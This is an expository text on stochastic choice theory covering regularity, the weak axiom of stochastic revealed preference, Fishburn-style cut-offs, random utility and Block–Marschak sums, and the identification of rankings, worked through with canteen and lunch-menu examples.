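A weaker condition requires only that if P(x,T) > 0 and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then P(x,S) > 0. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) call this the stochastic Chernoff axiom, and it is the Chernoff condition for the support C_0. They argue that an observer who is certain that a rational person finds x worth choosing from T must allow some chance that the person will choose x from S.

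Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, use the name weak regularity for the condition that if a person never chooses x when only x and y are available, they never choose x from any menu that contains y. In their example, Alice likes wine better than beer and beer better than soda. She sometimes chooses beer over wine and soda over beer, but never soda over wine. Weak regularity then implies that she never chooses soda when all three are available.

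The version for pairs is slightly weaker than the version for all menus. Suppose someone sometimes chooses x from every pair containing it and from a menu of four, but never from a menu of three within those four that also contains x. This violates the general version but not the one for pairs. The two versions are equivalent under another of Echenique and Saito's axioms, by which an option with a positive probability against each other member of a menu also has a positive probability in that menu. If x has a positive probability in T, the version for pairs gives it a positive probability in every pair within T that contains it, and this axiom extends that to every smaller menu containing x.

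A person who chooses each option in every menu with positive probability automatically satisfies weak regularity. The canteen customer therefore satisfies it while violating regularity, and Echenique and Saito note that one of their extensions of Luce's model can do the same. The condition is also sensitive to rare mistakes. If Alice takes soda from the full selection once in a thousand evenings, but never when only wine and soda are available, she violates weak regularity.

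### The weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference

Regularity compares two menus only if one contains the other. When prices change, however, a consumer can usually afford some new combinations of goods and can no longer afford some old ones, so neither menu contains the other. Bandyopadhyay, Dasgupta and Pattanaik (1999), in *Stochastic revealed preference and the theory of demand*, introduced a stochastic counterpart of WARP for such consumers. Their weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference requires that, for all menus S and T and every set A of options available in both,

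P(A,T) − P(A,S) ≤ P(S∖T, S),

where S∖T contains the options in S that are not in T. The left side is the probability that A gains when the menu changes from S to T. The right side is the probability with which the person used to choose something that is no longer available. A can gain only what the withdrawn options give up.

Suppose a customer takes soup with probability 0.5, curry with 0.3 and pasta with 0.2, and the canteen then replaces pasta with salad. Under the axiom, the probability of soup can rise to at most 0.7, because removing pasta frees only 0.2. The canteen customer with the three drinks violates the axiom. When juice runs out, her probability of taking coffee rises by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3, although she took juice with a probability of only 0.1.

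The axiom always implies regularity. If S ⊆ T, no option is withdrawn, so the right side is 0 and P(A,T) cannot exceed P(A,S). Dasgupta and Pattanaik prove that regularity also implies the axiom when P is known for every menu. Let D = S ∩ T, and let A be a non-empty subset of D. Since D lies inside both S and T, using regularity twice gives

P(A,T) ≤ P(A,D) = 1 − P(D∖A, D) ≤ 1 − P(D∖A, S) = P(A,S) + P(S∖T, S).

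The last step holds because every option in S belongs to exactly one of A, D∖A and S∖T. In the lunch example, the customer takes curry with probability 0.3 when pasta is available, so she must take it with probability at least 0.3 when soup is the only alternative. She then takes soup with probability at most 0.7, and adding salad cannot raise that probability.

The stochastic version of WARP is no stronger than regularity, even though regularity resembles the Chernoff condition, which is generally weaker than WARP. The traveller choosing between Paris and Rome, for example, satisfies the Chernoff condition and violates WARP. But the two conditions coincide for a rule that selects exactly one option from each menu. If such a rule selects x from S and y from T, and both menus contain both options, the Chernoff condition requires it to select both from S ∩ T, so x = y. The stochastic axiom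 generalises this single-valued form of WARP, and is much less demanding than complete rationality. The person who draws the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy with equal probability satisfies it but violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

### Missing menus

The proof uses the menu S ∩ T, for which there may be no data. Suppose a canteen has recorded choices only from {soup, curry, pasta} and {soup, curry, salad}, and one customer always takes soup from the first menu and curry from the second. Regularity holds because neither menu contains the other. The weak axiom fails because the probability of curry rises from 0 to 1 between the first menu and the second, even though the customer never took pasta, the only dish removed.

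Data on soup and curry alone would expose the problem, since regularity would require both to have probability 1. Data on all four lunches would also expose it, since regularity would give all four probability 0. It would rule out curry and pasta because the person always takes soup from the first menu, and soup and salad because they always take curry from the second.

Dasgupta and Pattanaik give a similar example of a consumer who buys two goods. She spends all her money, but buys the goods in one fixed proportion when the first costs no more than the second, and in another when it costs more. Suppose she has 10 to spend. At prices of 1 and 2, she buys two units of the first good and four of the second. At prices of 2 and 1, she buys four of the first and two of the second. Each bundle costs 8 at the other prices, so she could afford both bundles each time, and her choices violate WARP.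 Yet she satisfies the Chernoff condition, because a smaller budget never includes the bundle she bought with a larger one. So if all the menus are budgets of this kind, regularity does not restrict her choices.

Dasgupta and Pattanaik also give a condition on the recorded menus under which regularity implies the weak axiom. For any two recorded menus S and T with at least two options in common, there must be recorded menus S′ ⊆ S and T′ ⊆ T with the same options in common, such that either S′ ∩ T′ or S′ ∪ T′ is also recorded. If X is finite and the recorded menus do not meet this condition, some random choice function on them satisfies regularity but violates the axiom. Dasgupta and Pattanaik leave open whether the same is true when X is infinite.

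Two menus with only one option in common cannot violate the weak axiom, because P(A,S) and P(S∖T,S) then add up to 1. In an experiment that uses only pairs, the choices therefore cannot violate regularity or the weak axiom, even if they form a cycle.

The weak stochastic axiom also allows inconsistencies to cancel out. Suppose Ann chooses soup from a menu of soup, curry and pasta, but curry when salad replaces pasta, while Ben does the opposite. Each violates WARP, but together they choose soup and curry equally often from both menus, which satisfies the stochastic axiom. One person who alternates between Ann's choices and Ben's would produce the same probabilities. In *Demand aggregation and the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference*, Bandyopadhyay, Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2002) find that, for consumers with equal wealth who face the same prices, requiring combined demand to satisfy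 the axiom is weaker than requiring every consumer to satisfy WARP.

Bandyopadhyay, Dasgupta and Pattanaik (1999) point out in *A Stochastic Generalization of the Revealed Preference Approach* that the axiom is also weaker than random utility. Regularity does not imply random utility either.

### Regularity as a condition on absolute cut-offs

Regularity has an exact translation into deterministic rules, but the translation uses absolute cut-offs instead of Fishburn's relative ones. For each θ with 0 < θ ≤ 1, let

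D_θ(S) = {x in S : P(x,S) ≥ θ}.

P is regular if and only if D_θ satisfies the Chernoff condition for every θ. Suppose P is regular, x is in D_θ(T), and x ∈ S ⊆ T. Then P(x,S) ≥ P(x,T) ≥ θ, so x is in D_θ(S). For the converse, take any x ∈ S ⊆ T. If P(x,T) = 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let θ = P(x,T). Then x is in D_θ(T), and by the Chernoff condition it is also in D_θ(S), so P(x,S) ≥ θ = P(x,T).

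D_θ(S) may be empty, as with any absolute threshold. If the rule then selects the favourite, the equivalence fails in both directions. With this fallback, the canteen customer violates regularity but satisfies the Chernoff condition at every θ. At any θ up to 0.1, the rule keeps every drink in every menu, and above 0.1 it selects only tea from all three drinks and always keeps tea in the pairs that include it.

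Suppose a customer chooses juice with probability 0.4 whether the alternative is tea, coffee or both, and splits the remaining probability equally between tea and coffee when both are available. Her behaviour is regular. With θ = 0.5, however, the rule selects juice from the three drinks, because none of them reaches 0.5 and juice has the highest probability. It selects only tea from juice and tea, which violates the Chernoff condition.

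### Duplicates and the relative cut-offs

Under Fishburn's relative cut-offs, a duplicate of the favourite can bring another option into the set even when P is regular. Suppose a customer takes juice one time in five and tea otherwise. The canteen then adds a second urn of the same tea, and she uses the two urns equally often.

| On offer | Juice | Tea, first urn | Tea, second urn | Relative probability of juice |
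|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice and first urn | 0.2 | 0.8 | – | 0.25 |
| Juice and second urn | 0.2 | – | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Both urns | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Juice and both urns | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

These probabilities are regular because juice stays at 0.2 and each urn's probability falls when another option is added. But adding the second urn doubles the probability of juice relative to the most likely option, which now has 0.4 instead of 0.8. For every λ above 0.25 and up to 0.5, C_λ therefore includes juice when both urns are available but not when there is only one, which violates the Chernoff condition. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the same probabilities in a footnote but reverse the effect, saying that the option drops out when the duplicate is added.

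The proof for absolute cut-offs also works with P* in place of P, so every C_λ with λ > 0 satisfies the Chernoff condition if and only if an option's relative probability never rises when the menu grows. In Ok and Tserenjigmid's version, the condition fails at exactly those λ with P*(x,S) < λ ≤ P*(x,T) for some x ∈ S ⊆ T. Regularity prevents an option's probability from rising, but the favourite's probability can still fall by a larger proportion, which raises the option's relative probability.

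Adding more urns makes the failure worse. With four urns, each is chosen with probability 0.2, juice ties with them as the most likely choice, and the Chernoff condition fails for every λ above 0.25. With five, each urn is chosen with probability 0.16, and juice alone is the most likely choice. Even the rule that keeps only the most frequent choice then selects juice from the full menu but tea from every pair of juice and an urn.

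The Chernoff condition can also hold when regularity fails. Suppose another customer chooses tea with probability 0.6 against juice and 0.6 against coffee, and chooses equally often between juice and coffee. From all three she chooses tea with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Regularity fails because she is more likely to choose tea from the larger menu. The Chernoff condition holds at every λ because tea is always the favourite when available, and the probabilities of the other drinks relative to the favourite are lower in the larger menu.

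| Customer | Regularity (Chernoff at every absolute θ) | Chernoff at every relative λ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, as in Luce's model | holds | holds |
| Juice and two urns of tea | holds | fails for 0.25 < λ ≤ 0.5 |
| Tea rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | fails | holds |
| Original canteen customer | fails | fails for 1/9 < λ ≤ 1/8 |

Neither condition therefore implies the other. The third customer still violates the Condorcet condition at some λ, but some models that are λ-rational at every λ violate regularity.

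### Which condition bears on one person's rationality

The customer with two urns is behaving rationally, since she likes tea more often than juice and does not care which urn it comes from. An observer who uses λ = 0.4 and calls her inconsistent has mistakenly counted the same tea twice. Balakrishnan and colleagues reply that duplicates affect most models of random choice and call only for care in deciding what the options are. Treating both urns as one option solves the problem for exact copies. It helps less with two similar black teas that compete for the same customers, because they can split the favourite's share in the same way and it may be unclear whether they are one option or two.

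Balakrishnan and colleagues add that the effect may be desirable or concerning, depending on one's view of mistakes. If the customer took juice only when her attention lapsed and she picked at random, the probability of juice would fall from 0.2 with one urn to about 0.13 with two. It stays at 0.2, which suggests that she sometimes really wants juice and supports including it in the larger menu. But this equally supports including juice in the pair, and under anonymity the observer cannot use evidence from one menu to interpret another.

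Absolute cut-offs do not solve the problem of duplicates either. At θ = 0.45, the first urn is in the set when paired with juice, where it has probability 0.8, and when paired with the second urn, where it has probability 0.5. When all three are available, no option reaches 0.45, so the set is empty. This violates the Condorcet condition instead of the Chernoff condition. The same happens with someone who is indifferent among three different drinks and takes each equally often. At θ = 0.45, both drinks are in the set for each pair, but the set for all three is empty. Fishburn's cut-offs keep all three drinks at every λ, which describes an indifferent person better. An absolute rule can satisfy the Chernoff condition at every θ partly because its sets can be empty.

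Regularity has a more serious weakness as a test of one person's rationality. The politician who tosses a coin to choose between two opposed programmes satisfies it, because each programme gives a fixed ranking and the coin does not depend on the menu. So even if the politician is irrational, a test of regularity will not show it.

Violating regularity also does not prove that someone's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the New York traveller, who cannot rank Paris and Rome, is also offered the same Paris trip for a dollar more. The traveller never takes the more expensive trip when the cheaper one is available, but the cheaper one now looks like a bargain, so they choose it over Rome six times in ten instead of five. Experimenters have observed shifts of this kind. Regularity fails, but the traveller's preferences could be the same throughout, with the cheaper Paris trip and Rome unbeaten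 in both menus. If the traveller also cannot rank the more expensive Paris trip against Rome and tosses a coin to choose between them, the Fishburn correspondences are rational for every λ up to 2/3. Above 2/3, the chosen set includes Rome when it is offered with either Paris trip alone but not when all three trips are offered, so the Condorcet condition fails.

One could object that a rational person's choices should not be affected by a trip they would never take. Ok and Tserenjigmid have some sympathy with this view, since their approach requires people to break ties consistently across nested menus. To count as fully rational, a person who is indifferent between x and y and chooses x more often from a large menu must also choose x more often from a smaller one. But this requirement concerns how people choose between options they do not rank strictly, and someone can violate it even if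 their preferences are consistent.

The duplicates example is therefore a better argument against treating every failure at an intermediate λ as irrational than for replacing the relative cut-offs with regularity. An observer who finds such a failure should check whether similar options have split the favourite's share before calling the person irrational.

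## Random utility as a mixture of deterministic choice functions

Regularity restricts choice probabilities without explaining where they come from. Random utility, under which the person draws a strict ranking for each choice, supplies an explanation. Each ranking R defines a completely rational choice correspondence whose sets all have a single member. Let P_R(x,S) be 1 if R selects x from S, and 0 otherwise. If the person draws R with probability μ(R), then

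P(x,S) = Σ μ(R) P_R(x,S), summing over all rankings R.

P is thus a weighted average, or mixture, of rational choice functions. *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* (Sprumont, 2025) describes this as the conventional interpretation of stochastic rationalizability. Fishburn's cut-offs work in the opposite direction, producing deterministic rules from P.

The mixture model restricts P only because it requires the rules to be rational. With three options, 24 rules select one option from each menu, since the full menu allows three choices and each of the three pairs allows two. Only six of these rules come from rankings. A mixture of all 24 can reproduce any P, because the person could make a separate draw for each menu with the recorded probabilities. When can a mixture of only the six rational rules reproduce P?

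### Block–Marschak sums

Suppose that random utility holds for x, y and z. The probability that x ranks above y is P(x,{x,y}), and the probability that x ranks above both others is P(x,{x,y,z}). The difference is the probability of the ranking zxy, in which x is above y but below z. The observer can therefore use such differences to find out where x tends to rank.

A fourth option w adds a step:

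q(x,{x,y}) = P(x,{x,y}) − P(x,{x,y,z}) − P(x,{x,y,w}) + P(x,{x,y,z,w}).

The first term covers all rankings with x above y. The second removes those in which x is also above z, and the third removes those in which x is also above w. The second and third terms both remove the rankings with x at the top, so the last term adds these back once. The result is the probability that z and w are both above x and y is below it.

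Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, introduced the general version. For any menu S and any x in S,

q(x,S) = Σ (−1)^|T∖S| P(x,T), summing over all menus T that contain S,

where |T∖S| is the number of options that T adds to S. Under random utility, q(x,S) is the probability that x ranks above the rest of S and below everything outside S. No probability is negative, so a random utility function must have non-negative sums throughout. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, and Barberà and Pattanaik (1986), in *Falmagne and the Rationalizability of Stochastic Choices in Terms of Random Orderings*, took up his result in economics. The theorem is that P is a random utility function if and only if q(x,S) ≥ 0 for every menu S and every x in S.

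### Recovering rankings from the sums

Proving the converse requires constructing a distribution over rankings from the sums alone. A short proof by Samuel Fiorini, which Turansick (2021) builds on in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, treats the sums as a flow. The proof starts with the set X of all options and removes one option at a time until none is left. Each order of removal corresponds to one ranking, with the best option removed first. The proof assigns the amount q(x,S) to the step that removes x from S.

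The steps out of X carry the probabilities P(x,X), which add up to 1. At every other non-empty set S, as much flows out as flows in. The outflow minus the inflow is

Σ (−1)^|T∖S| [P(S,T) + P(T∖S,T)], summing over all T that contain S,

where P(S,T) is the probability that the choice from T lies in S. The bracket always equals 1, because the person chooses something from T. The signs then cancel, since half of the sets T add an even number of options to S and half add an odd number.

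If no amount is negative, the observer can find a route from X to the empty set on which every step carries a positive amount. The observer gives the corresponding ranking a probability equal to the smallest amount on the route, then subtracts that amount from each step. Inflow still equals outflow everywhere, and at least one more step now carries nothing. After finitely many rounds no flow is left, and the probabilities of the rankings add up to 1.

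This distribution reproduces P. By construction, the rankings that place x above the rest of T and below everything else have total probability q(x,T). In any ranking, x is best in S exactly when x and the options below it form a set T that contains S. The probability that x is best in S is therefore the sum of q(x,T) over all such T, and inverting the definition of q shows that this sum is P(x,S).

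With n options there are n2^(n−1) sums to check, which is 12 for three options and 5,120 for ten. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, so checking the sums is much less work than trying out mixtures of rankings.

The theorem requires data on every menu. When some menus are missing, the observer must check whether any probabilities for them would make all the sums non-negative. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) develops fast algorithms for this, but the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is quick in every case. Data on pairs alone can leave choices from larger menus undetermined. In an example of Sprumont's with three options, each option in every pair is chosen half the time. This fits a person who draws the ranking xyz or zyx with equal probability, and also one who draws xzy or yzx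 with equal probability. From the full menu, the first person takes x or z and the second takes x or y.

### With three options, regularity is enough

For three options the rankings can be written down directly. The ranking xyz is the only one in which y beats z without also beating x, so its probability has to be

μ(xyz) = P(y,{y,z}) − P(y,{x,y,z}),

and the other five follow the same pattern. Regularity makes all six numbers non-negative. The two rankings with x on top have a combined weight of

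[P(y,{y,z}) + P(z,{y,z})] − [P(y,{x,y,z}) + P(z,{x,y,z})] = 1 − [1 − P(x,{x,y,z})] = P(x,{x,y,z}),

which is the right probability for the full menu, and it follows that the six weights add up to 1. For the pair {x,y}, the rankings with x above y are the two with x on top and zxy. Their combined weight is P(x,{x,y,z}) + P(x,{x,y}) − P(x,{x,y,z}), or simply P(x,{x,y}). Every regular P on three options is therefore a random utility function, and only one distribution over rankings generates it.

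For the customer who chooses between juice and two urns of the same tea, the formula gives a weight of 0.4 to each ranking with an urn first and juice last, 0.1 to each ranking with juice first, and 0 to the two rankings with juice between the urns. For the original canteen customer, the formula gives the ranking of juice over tea over coffee a weight of 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so no mixture of rankings fits her choices.

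### With four options, it is not

Consider the following probabilities for x, y, z and w.

| Menu | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x, y, z | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 | – |
| x, y, w | 0.45 | 0.275 | – | 0.275 |
| x, z, w | 1/3 | – | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y, z, w | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All four | 0.3 | 0.7/3 | 0.7/3 | 0.7/3 |

P is regular, but the sum for x at {x,y} is 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.3 = −0.1, so P is not a random utility function.

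The conflict can be shown without the formula. If the person chooses by drawing a ranking at random, x is above y with probability 0.5. Adding z to this pair lowers the probability of choosing x by 0.05, so x is above y but below z with probability 0.05. The same holds for w. The probability that x is above y but below at least one of z and w is therefore at most 0.1, so x is above all three with probability at least 0.4. But the person chooses x from the full menu with probability only 0.3.

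A new option cannot take more from x in a large menu than in a small one, because some of the rankings in which it beats x may already have another option above x. Here z violates this rule by taking 0.05 from x in the small menu {x,y} but 0.15 once w is present. Im calls the condition supermodularity and gives Block and Marschak's result that, with four options, it and regularity together are equivalent to random utility. The two conditions are enough because they make every sum in the flow non-negative. Sums at the full menu are choice probabilities, sums at menus of three are non-negative by regularity, and sums at pairs are non-negative by supermodularity. The sum at a single option equals the inflow from the pairs, so it is non-negative too.

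Adding a fifth option introduces sums over eight menus with alternating signs, which are hard to interpret except through the rankings they are supposed to count. Regularity has some appeal to people who have never heard of random utility, but the higher conditions have little. In the 1980s, Pattanaik and Barrett similarly doubted that random orderings offered a compelling standard of probabilistic rationality, and found regularity and Luce's axiom more intuitive.

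### Different rankings, same probabilities

With four or more options, P may not determine which rankings the person draws. Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998. Ann and Ben each draw one of two rankings of the lunch menu with equal probability.

| Place | Ann, half the time | Ann, otherwise | Ben, half the time | Ben, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soup | curry | soup | curry |
| 2 | curry | soup | curry | soup |
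| 3 | pasta | salad | salad | pasta |
| 4 | salad | pasta | pasta | salad |

Ann and Ben both split evenly between soup and curry when both are available, and take whichever is left when only one is. When neither is available, they split evenly between pasta and salad. Their choice probabilities are the same for every menu, although they have no ranking in common. If Ann takes soup over curry today, she would have taken pasta if only pasta and salad had been left, while Ben would have taken salad. An observer who sees one choice per draw cannot tell whether Ann or Ben is choosing.

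Two steps in the flow lead into the set {pasta, salad} and two lead out, each carrying half of the total. The sums fix these four amounts but not how much of each inflow continues along each outflow. Turansick proves that more than one distribution generates P if and only if two routes with positive flow meet at some set after differing earlier, and later separate again. Such routes need at least two options above the meeting point and two below, so the distribution is always unique with three options. In Luce's model every ranking has positive probability, so with four or more options its distribution over rankings is never the only one that fits.

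Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, show that two distributions generate the same P if and only if a finite series of swaps turns one into the other. Each swap starts with two rankings that have the same top k options in a different order and also order the remaining options differently. It exchanges their lower parts and moves equal amounts of probability from the old rankings to the two new ones. This turns Ann's rankings into Ben's and leaves every choice probability unchanged. The swaps never change the Block–Marschak sums, so the observer always knows how often x ranks just above a given set of options, even if the full rankings remain unknown.

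The distribution over rankings is unique if the observer can rule out enough rankings in advance, but with many options that means ruling out nearly all of them. According to Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, a set of rankings of n options on which every distribution is identifiable has at most (n−2)2^(n−1) + 2 members. This limit is all six rankings for three options, 18 of 24 for four, 50 of 120 for five, and fewer than one in 200 for nine.

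Such restrictions are easier to defend when the options have a known structure. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that choices among lotteries reveal the whole distribution of rankings if every ranking follows expected utility. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) extends this result to disappointment aversion, under which prizes better than the lottery's overall value count differently from worse ones. For weighted expected utility, another small departure from expected utility, the result holds with three prizes but fails with four.

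### Irrational rules in the mixture

The non-uniqueness is greater if the observer does not assume that the rules are rational. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, begin with a population choosing among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Everyone ranks frogs' legs last, but half rank chicken first and half rank steak first. Caliari and Petri compare this population with a second one, split equally between two rules based on Luce and Raiffa's story of a diner who changes his main course on learning that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs.

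| On offer | Chicken lovers | Steak lovers | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | chicken | steak | steak | chicken |
| Chicken and steak | chicken | steak | chicken | steak |
| Chicken and frogs' legs | chicken | chicken | chicken | chicken |
| Steak and frogs' legs | steak | steak | steak | steak |

Rules A and B both violate the Chernoff condition. Yet the second population produces the same probabilities as the first, because the switches in one direction offset the switches in the other.

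Caliari and Petri prove that a random utility function has such a wholly irrational representation if and only if a certain sum of probabilities is at least 1 for every ranking R. For each menu of two or more options, except the pair of R's two lowest options, the sum includes the probability that the choice differs from the menu's highest-ranked option under R.

The condition is necessary because an irrational chooser must depart from R in at least one of those menus. Someone who follows R in all of them is rational whatever they choose from the last pair, since reversing R's two lowest options only produces another ranking. If everyone is irrational, the probabilities of departure therefore add up to at least 1. For the chicken lovers' ranking, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, which just meets the condition. If chicken lovers made up 51 per cent of the population, the total would be 0.98,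 so some people would have to be rational.

The condition is easier to meet when the rankings disagree more. If some people rank chicken over steak over frogs' legs and the rest have the opposite ranking, a wholly irrational population can produce the same choice frequencies whenever each group makes up between one third and two thirds of the people. It can always do so if no ranking is held by more than a quarter of them. Having more options also makes the condition easier to meet, since there are more menus in which choices can depart from any given ranking.

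Partial irrationality is even harder to exclude. A random utility function can be represented as a mixture that includes some irrational rules whenever the person chooses more than one option with positive probability from some menu of at least three. Such a mixture results from taking two rankings that select different options from that menu and swapping their choices there, as in the table. Luce's model with three or more options meets this condition.

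Regularity limits the share of irrational choosers if they all make the same mistake. Suppose the six rankings of the three dishes are equally common among rational people, while everyone else takes chicken from the full menu but steak from chicken and steak. Regularity then requires at least six sevenths of the population to be rational. If Rules A and B are both present and neither is more than twice as common as the other, the irrational share can rise from one seventh to one third without violating regularity. If the two rules are equally common, regularity can hold even when nobody is rational.

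Conversely, a P that fails the Block–Marschak test may still require rational choosers. The canteen customer takes tea with probability 0.8 from the full menu but only 0.7 when coffee is the sole alternative, so she must follow an irrational rule at least one time in ten. But she passes over tea with probability 0.2 in the full menu and 0.3 in each of the two pairs that include it. These probabilities add up to 0.8, so at least one time in five she must follow a rule that selects tea wherever it is available, which is rational. The population of diners passes the test although it may contain no rational members. Caliari and Petri call this contrast a paradox of stochastic rationality.

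### Mixing other procedures

Some recent models replace the assumption that the rules are rational with a different restriction. In the progressive random choice of Filiz-Ozbay and Masatlioglu (2023), the observer fixes an order of the options, such as juice, tea, coffee, from weakest to strongest. The rules in the mixture must form a sequence in which each rule selects, from every menu, an option at least as far along the order as the previous rule's choice. One can picture a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strong a drink the canteen customer wants that day.

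| Day's number | All three | Juice and tea | Juice and coffee | Tea and coffee | Rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | juice | juice | juice | tea | yes |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | tea | juice | coffee | tea | no |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | tea | tea | coffee | tea | yes |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | tea | tea | coffee | coffee | no |
| 0.9 to 1 | coffee | tea | coffee | coffee | yes |

This is the only progressive mixture for this order that fits her figures exactly, and it makes her irrational on four days in ten. Yet a different mixture also fits them and needs an irrational rule on only one day in ten. On the other nine days, she ranks tea over coffee over juice on seven, juice over coffee over tea on one, and coffee over juice over tea on one. The progressive model gives a definite answer because it assumes an order, which the data cannot confirm.

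*Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) still assumes that each chooser maximises a utility, but lets that utility depend on how the options are framed. The test again uses Block–Marschak sums, together with a second set of sums that represent leakages from the flow. According to Caliari and Petri, the 2023 work of Dardanoni and colleagues instead assumes that the observer can link each person's choices across menus, which makes it possible to recover both preferences and cognitive limits.

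### Random utility as a standard for one person

Economists often call choices stochastically rational if they pass the Block–Marschak test. For a population, linked data can show whether the members really are rational. This is harder to show for one person who draws a new rule on every occasion, because each draw produces only one choice from one menu. A diner who takes steak from the full menu could be following the steak lovers' ranking or Rule A. The two differ only in what she would have taken at that moment had frogs' legs not been available, and a longer record of the same kind will not reveal that.

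An observer may still prefer the rational mixture out of charity. The predictions will be the same, because both mixtures give the same probabilities. But the observer is then assuming that the diner is rational, and the diner's choices are consistent with that assumption without being evidence for it.

A negative sum is more informative, but it does not prove irrationality either. In a random utility model, the distribution of rankings must be the same whatever is on the menu. Suppose a customer wants tea on cold days and juice on hot ones, and the canteen tends to run out of coffee on hot days. She will take tea more often when coffee is available than when it is not. Her choices violate regularity even though she follows a sensible ranking every day.

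Even an observer who knew that every draw was a ranking could not tell whether the person was rational. The customer whose tastes follow the weather has a reason for each change and the politician who tosses a coin between two programmes has none, but random utility does not distinguish between them. Suppose one of the politician's programmes ranks one extreme first, a compromise second and the opposite extreme last, and the other programme reverses this order. He supports the compromise half the time against either extreme, but never when both extremes are available. All his Block–Marschak sums are still non-negative, so he passes this stricter test as well as regularity.

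## When the deterministic approximations are rational

The politician who tosses a coin between two opposed programmes satisfies regularity and passes the Block–Marschak test. An observer can also examine him with Fishburn's cut-offs, by turning his probabilities into the choice correspondences C_λ and looking for a consistent ranking behind each one. The result depends on what counts as a ranking. Fishburn wanted a utility function, which compares every pair of options, whereas Ok and Tserenjigmid accept any preorder, including one that leaves some pairs unranked.

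### A utility function at every cut-off

Fishburn asked in 1978 for which P there is, at every cut-off λ, a utility function u_λ such that, for every S, C_λ(S) contains exactly the options in S with the highest u_λ. The function may vary with λ. This condition is restrictive, and the restrictions it places on P follow directly from the definitions.

Start with pairs, and write p*(y,x) for the relative probability of y in {x,y}. The cut-off keeps y in this pair exactly when p*(y,x) ≥ λ. If C_λ maximises u_λ, that is the same as u_λ(y) ≥ u_λ(x). Utilities are transitive, so whenever p*(z,y) and p*(y,x) both reach λ, p*(z,x) has to reach it too. For this to hold at every λ,

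p*(z,x) ≥ min{p*(z,y), p*(y,x)}

for any three options, in any order.

Now let x, y and z be in descending order, so that the person chooses x over y, y over z and x over z at least half the time. Then p*(x,y), p*(y,z) and p*(x,z) all equal 1. Comparing y with x by way of z gives p*(y,x) ≥ min{1, p*(z,x)} = p*(z,x). Comparing z with y by way of x gives p*(z,y) ≥ p*(z,x). So p*(z,x) is no larger than either of the other two and no smaller than the lesser of them, which leaves only

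p*(z,x) = min{p*(y,x), p*(z,y)}.

In ordinary probabilities this means p(x,z) = max{p(x,y), p(y,z)}. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x,z) to be at least that maximum, and the condition in Fishburn's question also requires it to be at most that maximum. Someone who chooses soup over curry 80 per cent of the time and curry over pasta 60 per cent of the time must therefore choose soup over pasta exactly 80 per cent of the time.

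In a larger menu S, an option has the highest utility exactly when it meets the cut-off in a pair with every other member of S. Its relative probability in S must therefore equal the lowest of its relative probabilities in those pairs, which is the one against the favourite. Conversely, any P that satisfies this requirement and the inequality for pairs has a utility function at every λ, because the pairwise comparisons are then complete and transitive and determine the choice from every menu.

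Even a person who meets this standard can violate regularity. Suppose a customer takes soup four times as often as each other dish on any menu that includes it. Without soup, she takes curry and pasta equally often, and each of them four times as often as salad. For λ up to 1/4, she looks indifferent among all four dishes. For λ above 1/4, she ranks soup first, curry and pasta tied for second, and salad last. A utility function can represent each ranking. But adding soup to a menu of curry, pasta and salad raises the probability that she takes salad from 1/9 to 1/7.

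### Luce's model and the just-noticeable difference

Luce's model always satisfies regularity but usually fails Fishburn's test. For example, if soup, curry and pasta have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the relative probability is 1/2 for curry against soup and for pasta against curry, but only 1/4 for pasta against soup.

| Cut-off λ | Soup, curry | Curry, pasta | Soup, pasta | All three | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
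| up to 1/4 | both | both | both | all | all equal |
| above 1/4, up to 1/2 | both | both | soup | soup, curry | soup above pasta only |
| above 1/2 | soup | curry | soup | soup | soup, curry, pasta |

At λ = 0.4, a utility function would have to assign soup the same value as curry and curry the same value as pasta, but soup a higher value than pasta, which is impossible. An incomplete ranking can represent these choices. If soup is ranked above pasta and curry is unranked against both, then soup and curry are the unbeaten options on the full menu, and C_0.4 selects exactly those two.

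The same thing happens with any three different weights. In Luce's model p*(z,x) is the product of p*(z,y) and p*(y,x), which are both positive and below 1, so it is smaller than either. The model therefore meets Fishburn's standard only if its weights take at most two different values.

What the cut-off does in Luce's model is simple to describe. It drops y in favour of x when u(y) < λu(x), or equivalently when

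log u(x) − log u(y) > log(1/λ).

The right side acts as a just-noticeable difference, psychologists' term for the smallest difference a person can detect. With λ = 0.4 it is about 0.92. Soup and curry differ by log 2, about 0.69, which is too little to register, and so do curry and pasta. Soup and pasta differ by about 1.39, which is enough. Because differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, "not noticeably different" is not a transitive relation. "Noticeably better" is transitive, so the cut-off always produces a preorder. The threshold here depends on the observer's choice of λ and does not measure the customer's palate. A lower λ raises it.

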